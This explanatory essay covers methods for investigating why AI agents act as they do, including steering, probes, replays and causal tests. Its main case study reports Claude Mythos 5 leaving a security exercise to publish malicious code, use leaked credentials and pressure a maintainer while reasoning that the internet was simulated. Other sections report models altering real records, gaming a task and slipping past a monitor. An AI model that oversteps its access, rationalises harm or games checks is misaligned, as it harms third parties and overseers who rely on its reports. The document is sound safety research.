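A model can represent a concept without using it. If the refund agent has read the note about high scores, a probe for that concept will probably respond whether or not the note affected the refund. To find out whether the representation mattered, an investigator has to change it and see whether the agent acts differently.

Changing activations to influence what a model does is called steering. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* describes a well-known demonstration in which the company amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude brought up the bridge in response to almost any question. If $v$ is the direction for a concept, scaled to length 1, an investigator can add more of it or remove it:

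$$h' = h + \alpha v \qquad\text{or}\qquad h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The investigator then lets the agent continue many times with and without the change, as in an edited replay, but the text stays the same. Removing one direction tests whether a particular representation contributed to the refund, which is a narrower test than deleting the note about high scores and measuring all of its effects together.

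Gurnee and colleagues did this in the blackmail test with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs (30 for each of six prompts), and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and fragments such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation".

| | Said it was a test | Attempted blackmail |
|---|---|---|
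| Unchanged model | 71% | 0 of 180 |
| Directions removed | 3% | 13 of 180 (7%) |

Awareness of the test was therefore one reason the model held back, but not the main one, because the altered model still declined in 93% of runs, mostly on ethical grounds. The size of the effect is less certain, because directions for words like "fake" and "experiment" presumably have other uses, and removing them may have made the model worse at noticing anything suspicious. Repeating the experiment with 28 unrelated directions removed instead would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the model.

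Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made that kind of comparison in a simpler setting. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of one activation, changed "rewarded" to "penalized", and had the reconstructor turn both versions back into activations. They used the difference,

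$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{original}}),$$

to steer the model at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when they steered it with a random vector.

This is stronger evidence than their earlier rhyme experiment, in which they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description and the model often ended its line with "mouse" or "house". That edit may only have made the word "mouse" more likely. The edit about rewards did not mention odd numbers, so the model's choice probably depended on what it represented about the reward. But small changes to the prompt altered this behaviour, and it did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

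Steering that fails is harder to interpret, because the investigator may have changed the right concept in the wrong place. The rhyme edit worked only about half the time, and the researchers suggest that the plan may have been spread over several tokens or have mattered most at a different layer.

### Thousands of positions, and one action

Probes, lenses and autoencoders usually read one token position at a time, but a decision can develop over thousands. Reading all of them often takes too much compute. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing a run of 10,000 tokens would take about five million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover runs longer than this, and many agents' runs are much longer.

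Sampling a few positions can miss relevant information. In the blackmail test, the descriptions revealed test awareness less often than the model's own writing did. Most of the 50 sampled tokens were far from the place where the model mentioned the test, and even the descriptions of tokens right next to it didn't reveal that awareness. What the descriptions reveal also depends on the layer. In a model with a deliberately hidden objective, an autoencoder that read a layer near the middle revealed the objective, while those trained on a later layer revealed only some of the habits that came from it.

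To explain a single action, an investigator can sensibly start just before the agent commits to it, for example at the token before the refund tool's name. The investigator should also look further back, since the agent may have settled on the refund while reading the memory entry. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents early work that instead extracts features from activations averaged over a whole turn. This should make long runs easier to survey, but an average can't show at which token a concept appeared.

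All of these methods require access to the model's activations, and steering also requires the ability to change them. For a closed model, usually only the developer has that access. Anthropic arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the incidents involving its models, and described METR's access to transcripts and staff as wide-ranging. But an outsider with only transcripts and interviews cannot run a probe or repeat a steering experiment.

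Outsiders can do this work on open models, and both Anthropic teams have released code for it. They could also run a closed agent's transcript through an open proxy model and read the proxy's activations. That may help them find relevant passages, but finding a concept in the proxy is not evidence that the acting model represented it. Steering the proxy would likewise test only the proxy's choices.

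## One full investigation, of Claude Mythos 5 in a security test

In 2026 Anthropic used nearly all of these methods to investigate one real incident. Its researchers read the agent's reasoning, questioned the agent, replayed parts of the run with edits and examined the model's activations. The agent, Claude Mythos 5, was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. The model then used credentials that one of those machines leaked to enter a security company's live database.

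The run lasted 1,881 actions. The question was why the model kept attacking once it had reached the real internet, and did not stop.

### How the explanation changed

When the company disclosed the incident on 30 July, along with two involving other models, it said the models had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* therefore reported that Mythos 5 had uploaded the package "believing it was part of a simulation". The evidence for this belief was the model's chain of thought, in which it regularly called the internet simulated.

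A month later, Anthropic was less sure. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggested that the models may have interpreted signs that what they saw was real in a way that let them keep believing it was a simulation. It left open whether they had knowingly disregarded those signs. It also partly blamed the test, because a model that has internet access but has been told it doesn't has a reason to doubt that what it reaches is real.

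Anthropic published the full assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), on 9 September. In it, the company withdrew the July explanation, writing that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only basis was what Claude said it believed. The new explanation combines biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, with recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

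If Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake about a confusing test, a better test would mostly prevent it from happening again. But a model that reasons its way to convenient conclusions could do so in other settings too.

The same reasoning text also misled one of the company's automated monitors. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when the transcript included the chain of thought, and about 50% when the researchers removed it and left only the messages, tool calls and results.

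### Whether the model could recognise the real internet

The researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could read the signs correctly. They showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run itself, however, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1%. It described the outputs as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and did not address the question in the other 27%.

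These figures are not quite comparable, because the researchers asked the copies directly and nobody asked the model during the run. That can't explain most of the gap, since the model called the outputs simulated far more often than it ignored the question. A better objection is that the copies had not read the prompt, which said there was no internet access. Anyone told that would reasonably want stronger evidence before concluding that a website was real.

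But the prompt stayed the same throughout the run. When the researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems, its answers varied.

| Part of the run | Answers that acknowledged possible real-world impact |
|---|---|
| Just after the model committed to uploading the package (about action 70) | up to 88% |
| Until about action 170 | around 60% |
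| By action 250 | about 15% |
| From the first shortening of the context (about action 870), including the upload itself (about action 1,400) | near zero |
| After the second shortening (about action 1,690) | about 40%, then about 30% |

Evidence that the situation was real was growing during this time, so an unbiased reader should have become more worried. The answers also changed suddenly when the harness shortened the context, which suggests that they depended a good deal on how the latest summary described the situation, and so may not have reflected any settled belief.

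Two smaller effects, which Anthropic considers modest, fit the same pattern. When the researchers presented the question as a private note that the operators would not read, admissions of possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. The model also admitted possible harm in 13% of answers immediately after a dangerous action, compared with 17% after other actions. The wording of the private question may have hinted that there was something to admit, which would raise the rate even if the model had not been holding anything back.

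The model's answers also changed under pressure. At action 81 it put the chance that its target was a real outside system at 5%. Asked why it was going ahead, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most, although it had received no new evidence. When the model admitted some possibility of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it then said it was certain that everything was simulated, and in 7% it stopped or limited its actions. The researchers point out that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of a belief, but they found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

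### What changed its actions

If the model attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it attack less often. The researchers replayed the run from action 58, when the model was still exploring, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to the upload. They edited the preceding tool results to include signs that the internet was real or fake, such as genuine or invented security certificates, and let the model continue for five turns.

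In replays of action 67, the model wrote that the internet might be real more often when it saw signs that it was, with the share rising from about 11% to 88%. The share of replays in which it acted outside the practice system stayed at about 45%. In replays of action 58, that share was between 74% and 89% whichever signs the model saw. In one replay, the model wrote that it was looking at the real index "or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

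This is strong evidence against the July explanation, though it does not show that the model was indifferent to whether the internet was real. A model that acknowledged the internet might be real, but went ahead whenever a simulation remained possible, would produce the same results. Another edit supports that reading. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. This suggests that the model's beliefs did affect its actions, but that doubt was not enough to stop it. Real servers seldom carry such a statement, however, so the model may also have taken the line as a warning from whoever ran the exercise.

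The researchers suspected that Mythos 5 continued partly because it had already started. To test this, they inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the message was the last thing the model read, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. When one turn of its own activity followed the message, it stopped in 55%, with two turns in 45%, and with three in 40%. Without the message, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

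Momentum may explain some of the misconduct in the other replays too, since they all started partway through a run. It would also explain the biased reasoning more simply, because a model that has said two hundred times that the internet is simulated may keep saying so out of consistency.

### Weak signs from inside the model

The researchers also looked for doubts that the model did not write down. With the template lens, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" stood out at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% in matched control text. Similarly, for 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly called its environment simulated, natural language autoencoders produced descriptions indicating that it was real, although the surrounding text gave no such indication.

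Some of these descriptions can be interpreted innocently. In one case, the model's reasoning mentioned a simulated payment page, while the description said a real payment page had loaded. "Real" might only have meant that the page worked rather than showing an error message. The researchers also searched 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless, and found stable signs of rationalization in 103 of them (4%). They treat all of these readings as inconclusive on their own.

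Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the model's answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That ranking seems wrong for this incident. The mistaken explanation in July came from the chain of thought, and the edited replays did the most to overturn it.

### Two other models in similar tests

Another of the three incidents involved an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model reached the real internet. It used about 50,000 tokens testing whether what it saw was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. It then broke into an outside system. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

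The researchers replayed the run from the moment the model recognized that its target was real, for up to ten actions each time. The model backed off in only 5.5% of replays, and in none when a fictitious company name replaced the real one. In this setting, the real name was therefore necessary for stopping but seldom sufficient, and the good outcome in the original run depended heavily on chance. Someone who read only the transcript might wrongly conclude that the model stops when it learns that its target is real.

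How worrying this is depends on whether the model decides afresh each time. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within a hundred actions would be

$$1-(1-0.055)^{10} \approx 0.43.$$

If its decisions are strongly correlated, it might carry on indefinitely. The researchers don't know which is closer to the truth.

When the investigators began the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it backed off every time. When they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated, it never backed off, and with a neutral opening it backed off in 14% of replays. A firm conclusion about reality clearly governed what this model did, but its reading of the evidence was skewed. During its deliberation it judged 31% of the evidence to be real, whereas a separate copy judged 66% of the same evidence to be. In replays of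 the deliberation, it concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation.

When asked about this, the research model always admitted at least some bias, and 60% of its answers admitted it fully. But Anthropic's example question is leading. The model was told that it had explained away the evidence that the internet was real, and was then asked whether that was biased.

The test was part of the cause, because it gave the model no way to stop. When the researchers changed the instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty, it did so in every replay that started where the target shut down. In a fourth incident, which the company found later, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to end its task eight times but couldn't because of a fault in the harness.

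Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour needs a different explanation. Its fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company, and the model attacked the real company's website, downloaded user records and altered some of them. It never thought the site was a simulation. When the researchers paused the run and asked, the model said in 89% of its answers that the company was real, and in 75% that its own access to the system was authorised. It thought the most likely explanation was that the company had an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise.

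The researchers therefore varied the signs of reality and the signs of permission separately. The table shows how often Opus 4.7 then acted against the real site.

| Edit | Only read pages or data | Altered data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Any action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
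| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that the attack was unauthorised had a large effect on the model's behaviour, while more proof that the company was real had almost none. These results distinguish between two explanations that predict the same behaviour in the original run. They don't excuse the model, because the question of ownership or authorisation came up in its reasoning in only 1.5% of replays.

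### Bias, recklessness and the search for a cause in training

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 showed both biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that the model had a goal beyond the exercise, tried to hide evidence or coordinated with other agents. The evidence for recklessness is stronger than for biased reasoning, because the model often acknowledged that it might cause harm and went ahead anyway.

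Biased reasoning alone can't explain why Mythos 5 behaved worse than its predecessors. The company ran its models through 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning and had a model grade the results from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and several older models, including Opus 4.6, scored worse. But in a separate simulation of a capture-the-flag exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 21% for Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough because the scenarios differed, but something besides bias must have made Mythos 5 more dangerous, perhaps greater recklessness or greater ability.

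That simulation also provides some evidence for a milder view of the model. In every run with severe harm, Mythos 5 had written that something was fake. In 76% of those runs it meant the whole environment, and in the other 24% it meant only the people or accounts it dealt with. It was right, because the exercise was simulated, so these runs are a poor test of whether it would convince itself of something false.

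The researchers then searched the model's training for a cause. They found mild forms of biased reasoning, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules. A classifier flagged such reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% later on. The rate should have risen if training had directly rewarded this reasoning.

Reckless or dishonest acts that the model justified by calling the environment simulated were much rarer, at about 0.025% of episodes. They were concentrated in computer-use tasks whose flaws made the intended solution unavailable. This rate also fell during training, but it was higher in Mythos 5 than in most other recent models.

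Leaving some exercises out of training probably contributed. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included early forms of exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible. Employees found the other version more usable, and the company released it, a decision it now calls a mistake. In a later experiment, the researchers took a checkpoint from midway through training and continued training it with a broader set of such exercises. Its average bias score fell from about 5.2 to about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

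This shows that more training of this kind would have reduced the bias, but it does not show where the bias came from. Anthropic says it found no definitive root cause and does not fully understand why the problem was so severe in Mythos 5.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

Mythos 5 also attacked real people in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. This time the testers had deliberately given it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) states that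 no real-world harm resulted.

AISI had been more cautious than Anthropic about what the model believed. In August, AISI's researchers said they were unsure to what extent the model "believed it was in a fictional test scenario", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

For the institute's October technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack from a point where the harness had replaced the earlier transcript with a summary. The summary had used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, which passed the error on, so the researchers replaced those words with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and let the model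 continue with simulated tools. In separate replays, they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack, either preparing it or carrying it out, in all 25 replays. The researchers then added a section to the summary saying "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still continued in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 30%.

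These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's, where one unambiguous line ended the original plan. Much of the difference may come from where the information was placed. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool result and ran the replays for only a few turns, while AISI put its additions in a summary and then let the model act for up to 50 turns. Anthropic's scope reminder quickly lost its effect, so a warning in a summary probably would too. The two studies also used different incidents and defined an attack differently.

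Järviniemi and colleagues then examined how the model argued that the maintainer was simulated. They listed 15 kinds of justification they considered clearly invalid and counted them in several models' answers. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 17%, it assumed that the attack was authorised and argued that, because a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on a stranger, the stranger must be part of the exercise.

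They infer that the reasoning was motivated, probably by a drive to complete the task, and give two reasons. Mythos 5 used invalid justifications more often than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability can't explain them. Every invalid justification also supported the conclusion that let the model continue.

The second reason is weaker than it looks. Anthropic notes that many training environments are simulations, so its models may lean towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are uncertain. This habit would also produce errors in only one direction, even if the model had no motive for them. A better test would be a task that the model could complete only if its surroundings were real. A model with the habit would still tend to say they were simulated, while one that reasons towards finishing its task would start finding reasons to believe they were real.

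Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that doing so would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

To see how common such attacks are, AISI also built 100 simulated security challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. Better training may partly explain the low rates of the newer Claude models, but those models also suspected much more often that they were in a test of alignment. Mythos 5 expressed that suspicion in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the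 improvement would carry over to real work.

The two organisations worked closely and shared their findings, so their conclusions are not fully independent. Each also has a stake in the outcome, because Anthropic trained the model and AISI ran the test that gave it internet access. METR, the outside evaluator, is to examine both sets of transcripts. Its agreement with Anthropic covers all four of the company's incidents, lasts eight weeks but can be extended, and allows employees to share confidential information. Anthropic has also published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so anyone can check its reading of the chain of thought.

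## When the evidence for an explanation is good enough

Anthropic had to withdraw its first explanation of the Mythos 5 incident, even though that explanation matched almost everything the model had written. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that confusing plausible explanations with faithful ones is dangerous, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when it has legal consequences. Readers can judge from the transcript whether an explanation is plausible, but they have to test it to find out whether it is faithful.

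### Six tests

An explanation of one decision should pass six tests:

1. It answers the contrast in the question.
2. Changing the factor it names changes how often the action occurs.
3. It predicts cases that nobody used to form it.
4. It does better than rival explanations where their predictions differ.
5. Independent methods agree with it.
6. It states its level and scope.

The contrast matters because evidence about one alternative may not apply to another. When a language model chooses between candidates, its stated reason for rejecting one is often that the profile lacked some fact. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) describes testing such a reason by supplying the missing fact. In one case, the researchers added a sentence to a film's profile saying that its director had died in 2010. The model then chose the film it had rejected and cited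 the new sentence. Such a switch is convincing evidence for the stated reason only if an irrelevant sentence of the same length doesn't also cause it, since the model may favor a fuller profile.

The reason for changing the factor comes from the philosopher James Woodward, whose *Making Things Happen* (2003) holds that an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if things had been different. On this account, $C$ is a cause of the action $a$ if some intervention on $C$ changes the probability of $a$:

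$$P(a \mid do(C=c)) \neq P(a \mid do(C=c')).$$

*Do* means that someone sets $C$ rather than just observing it. Suppose the refund agent gives more refunds in conversations where the note about high scores is present. The memory system may fetch that note mainly when customers are angry, in which case the anger could explain the refunds. Adding and deleting the note in the same conversation rules this out. Woodward also requires that the intervention affect the outcome only through $C$, so a replay that changes a task's wording along with its stakes doesn't qualify.

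Testing an explanation by prediction guards against explanations fitted to runs that someone had already read. If the refund agent follows past ratings, it should also give away free shipping when a note says that free shipping earned high scores. Simulatability gain measures this predictive success over many cases. A correct list of causes may still not be enough to predict what a model does. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, gave small models rules, such as one to classify a patient as needing immediate care if the note contained both of two code words. Gemma4-31B then predicted one model's answers. Given only the important words and their scores, it was wrong in all ten cases where the note contained just one of the two words. When the explanation also indicated that the words worked together, Gemma4-31B was right in all ten. Of the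 other three predictors, one improved almost as much and two barely improved.

Rivals matter because a result that every explanation predicts favours none of them. If $E$ is the result and $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the explanations, the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}.$$

A striking result can leave this ratio close to 1. In one test, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would make GPT-3.5 better at maths in general, and it often wrote the validation set into the prompt. It stopped when the harness made it state after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* concludes that the model had shown poor judgement rather than gamed the task. But a model that knew it was cheating might also stop if it had to report on itself every turn, so the experiment does little to distinguish the two explanations.

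Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, designed their experiment so that two rival explanations would predict different behavior. A model might do what its developers want, or it might do whatever it believes is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its work. Both explanations predict the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore trained copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed.

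They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late version broke an explicit promise to its supervisor in 87% of runs when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. The rates for an early version were 40% and 24%, so the tendency to follow the grader seems to have grown during training.

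*Model Incrimination* uses agreement between methods as its main standard, because nobody can look up a model's true motive. Agreement is weak evidence if the methods can fail in the same way. The chain of thought and the agent's later answers come from the same model reading much the same text, so one misreading can produce both. Measurements of the model's internals can also be misled by wording that would mislead a human reader. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two deception probes on honest texts such as open sarcasm and an actor's recital of a lie. The probes often classified these texts as deceptive, apparently because they responded to the wording. An edited replay is a better second source because it measures what the agent does.

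An explanation must state its level, because evidence about the input doesn't establish a motive. It must also state its scope, because an agent may act for other reasons elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues accordingly treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. The scope also includes the method used to count the behaviour. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judge models and cut-off rules, the share judged misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

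### When two causes would each have been enough

Changing the named factor is the most important of these tests, but a true explanation can fail it. Suppose an agent that pays invoices rejects one that has no order number and comes from a supplier on a list of blocked companies. Either problem alone would be enough for the agent to reject it. If an investigator adds the order number or takes the supplier off the list, but not both, the agent still rejects the invoice. The test therefore makes it seem that neither problem mattered, when at least one must have.

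Philosophers call this overdetermination. They distinguish it from preemption, in which one cause produces the outcome and prevents the other from operating. Suppose the agent opens the list of blocked companies only when an invoice has an order number. This invoice had none, so the agent rejected it without opening the list. If the investigator adds a number, the agent opens the list and rejects the invoice because the company is blocked. The missing number again seems to make no difference, although it was the agent's only reason for the original rejection.

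Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a remedy, which Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified. Under the modified definition, $C$ is an actual cause of the event $E$ if three conditions hold:

- $C$ and $E$ both happened.
- There is a set of other facts, $W$, such that if $W$ stays as it actually was and $C$ changes, $E$ does not happen.
- No smaller part of $C$ meets the second condition.

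In symbols, the second condition is

$$[\,C \leftarrow c',\; W \leftarrow w\,]\;\neg E,$$

where $w$ is the actual state of $W$ and $c'$ is a different value of $C$. If $W$ is empty, this is the ordinary test of removing the cause.

In the preemption case, let $W$ be the fact that the agent never opened the list. If the investigator holds $W$ fixed and adds the order number, the agent pays, so the missing number is a cause. The blocked listing is not a cause, because the agent never read it. In the overdetermined case, the agent had read both facts before deciding, and neither meets the definition alone. Removing both leads to payment, so the definition counts the pair as the cause and each fact as part of it.

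An investigator can apply this with replays, but the log is at least as important. Removing both facts leads to payment in either version of the story, so a replay without them can't show which version is true. The log settles this because it records whether the agent opened the list. Keeping the list closed in a replay also causes a practical problem. If the agent finds the tool missing, it may refuse to pay because it can't check the supplier, and the edit would then have caused the refusal.

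The problem is common when models are very sure of an answer. In one of Delaunay's examples, a model gave a 98.7% probability that a patient with a drooping face and slurred speech needed immediate care. Removing any single word changed this by less than one percentage point, and leave-one-out ranked "glasses", from a remark about reading glasses, as the third most important word. Delaunay also planted rules that either of two code words could trigger. Leave-one-out found the code words with a precision of 0.64 on these rules, compared with at least 0.95 when there was only one code word. Shapley methods, which remove words in many combinations, scored 0.97 to 0.99.

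Once an investigator suspects two factors, four conditions are enough to show how they combine. Let $v(A,B)$ be the rate of the action with both factors present, $v(A)$ and $v(B)$ the rates with one of them, and $v(\varnothing)$ the rate with neither. The interaction is

$$I = v(A,B) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent rejects 98% of invoices with both problems, 97% with only the missing number, 96% with only the blocked supplier and 5% with neither. Then $I = -0.90$, and a strongly negative value means that either factor alone is enough. If both were needed, the rates for invoices with only one problem would be near 5% and $I$ would be strongly positive. In Delaunay's tests, the sign of $I$ was right in 98 to 100% of cases. Those tests used explicit rules and the models made one decision at a time, so the results would probably be less clear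 for an agent's long run.

Halpern's definition assumes that causes determine their effects, which isn't true of a sampled agent. The natural change is to require instead that $E$ become much less likely. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) builds on the modified definition in a probabilistic setting. Philosophers still disagree about the definition. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues for a principle that both main theories in Halpern and Pearl's tradition violate. An investigator can avoid most of this dispute by reporting the rates under all four conditions, because those rates remain useful whichever definition is right.

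### When the action was unlikely

Suppose the refund agent gives a refund in 5% of replays with the note about high scores and in 0.5% without it. When one customer gets a refund, the replays explain why a refund had a 5% chance, but not why it happened in this conversation rather than in another just like it.

The philosopher Carl Hempel held that a statistical explanation has to show that the event was highly probable. By that standard, nobody could explain this refund. Richard Jeffrey disagreed, arguing that people who understand a chance process understand its unlikely results as well as its likely ones. Wesley Salmon thought an explanation lists the factors that change an event's probability, including those that lower it. Peter Railton held that an explanation derives the event's probability from the underlying mechanism and then adds that the event occurred. His example was the decay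 of a uranium nucleus. Physics can give the probability of the decay, but no reason why it happens at one moment rather than another.

Railton's model fits the refund well. The note raised the chance of a refund from 0.5% to 5%, an instruction to offer refunds sparingly may have kept it from being higher, and in this run the refund happened. Salmon would include the instruction, even though it made the refund less likely. Hempel's demand seems too strict for agents, because it would leave rare actions unexplained even when their causes are clear. On these numbers, a shop with 10,000 similar conversations should expect about 500 refunds, at least nine in ten of which depend on the note.

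Unlike with a uranium nucleus, something did differ between the run with a refund and the run without one, because the system uses a generated random number to pick each word. An investigator who had that number and could reproduce the computation exactly could repeat the choice. This would answer the question only in a trivial sense, because the number has nothing to do with refunds and gives the shop nothing to fix. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites earlier work that treats the randomness of model decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstructing an incident. That randomness limits what anyone can say about a single run much more than what they can learn about the chances of a refund.

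Finding where chance entered is more useful. The investigator can resample from successive points and see where the probability of the action jumps. In the secret-number task, for example, much depended on how Kimi K2.5's reasoning happened to begin. There may be no explanation except chance for why the model wrote a particular opening paragraph, but that paragraph explains much of what followed.

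### When there is no sign of intent

Investigators who suspect that an agent knowingly did wrong often look for signs of it and find none. The value of that result depends on how often the test would have found signs if the agent had known. Let $d$ be the probability that the test gives a positive result when the intent is present, and $f$ the probability that it does so when the intent is absent. After a negative result,

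$$\text{new odds of intent} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{1-d}{1-f}.$$

Suppose the investigator starts with even odds and the test never gives a false alarm. A negative result then lowers the probability of intent from 50% to 44% if $d$ is 0.2, and to 9% if $d$ is 0.9.

Nobody knows $d$ for the test that gave Kimi K2 Thinking a chance to cover up its workaround, so the negative result is weak evidence. More runs would measure the rate of cover-ups more exactly, but they wouldn't solve this problem. If the agent didn't understand that a narrow review would hide the workaround, a thousand runs would show as little sign of intent as ten. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends changing one's mind very little after a failed prediction, unless there is strong reason to think that the experiment would have worked if the hypothesis were true. The best such reason is a positive control,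 a case where the intent is known to exist and the test finds it.

If a test with a good positive control finds no concealment, an investigator can say that it would probably have found concealment of the kind used in the control. An honest mistake still needs separate evidence, such as the agent stopping as soon as someone corrects its misunderstanding, while its incentives stay the same.

### Testing the methods on known motives

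To get positive controls, researchers deliberately train a motive or behaviour into a model, which they call a model organism, by analogy with laboratory animals. Højmark and colleagues made three from gpt-oss-120b, an open model, training one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They then checked whether their method could identify which model had which motive.

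An early version of the method failed. It changed the model's beliefs about one party at a time, and every organism responded about equally to all of them. The models' reasoning showed why. One organism, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, had read documents saying that European law preferred a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The researchers therefore switched to documents that set two parties against each other. If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often the model uses style $f$ when the grader wants it and the developer wants the opposite, the new measure is

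$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers might never have noticed the flaw in the early version without organisms whose target they knew.

The new measure identified all three targets on short programming tasks. On the other three sets of tasks, it still worked for the organisms trained to please the grader and the leadership, but the one trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the organism, because the original model already favoured the grader and this organism had learned its motive least well. That is plausible, and training had moved the organism towards users in relative terms. But explaining away every failure would leave the method untested, so settling the question would take a better-trained organism.

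*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger check on 720 small models, each trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. A typical rule might depend on three of ten facts about a request. Some models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some to cite a false rule, and the rest learned no explanations. An investigating model saw ten decisions, sometimes with extra information, and had to predict others. The table gives its accuracy in percent. Relevance patching is a gradient-based method that scores how much each fact contributed to the decision.

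| Explanations the models had learned | Ten decisions only | With the model's own explanation | With relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 76.4 | 79.7 |
| True | 73.0 | 81.8 | 79.4 |
| False | 75.0 | 73.1 | 78.7 |

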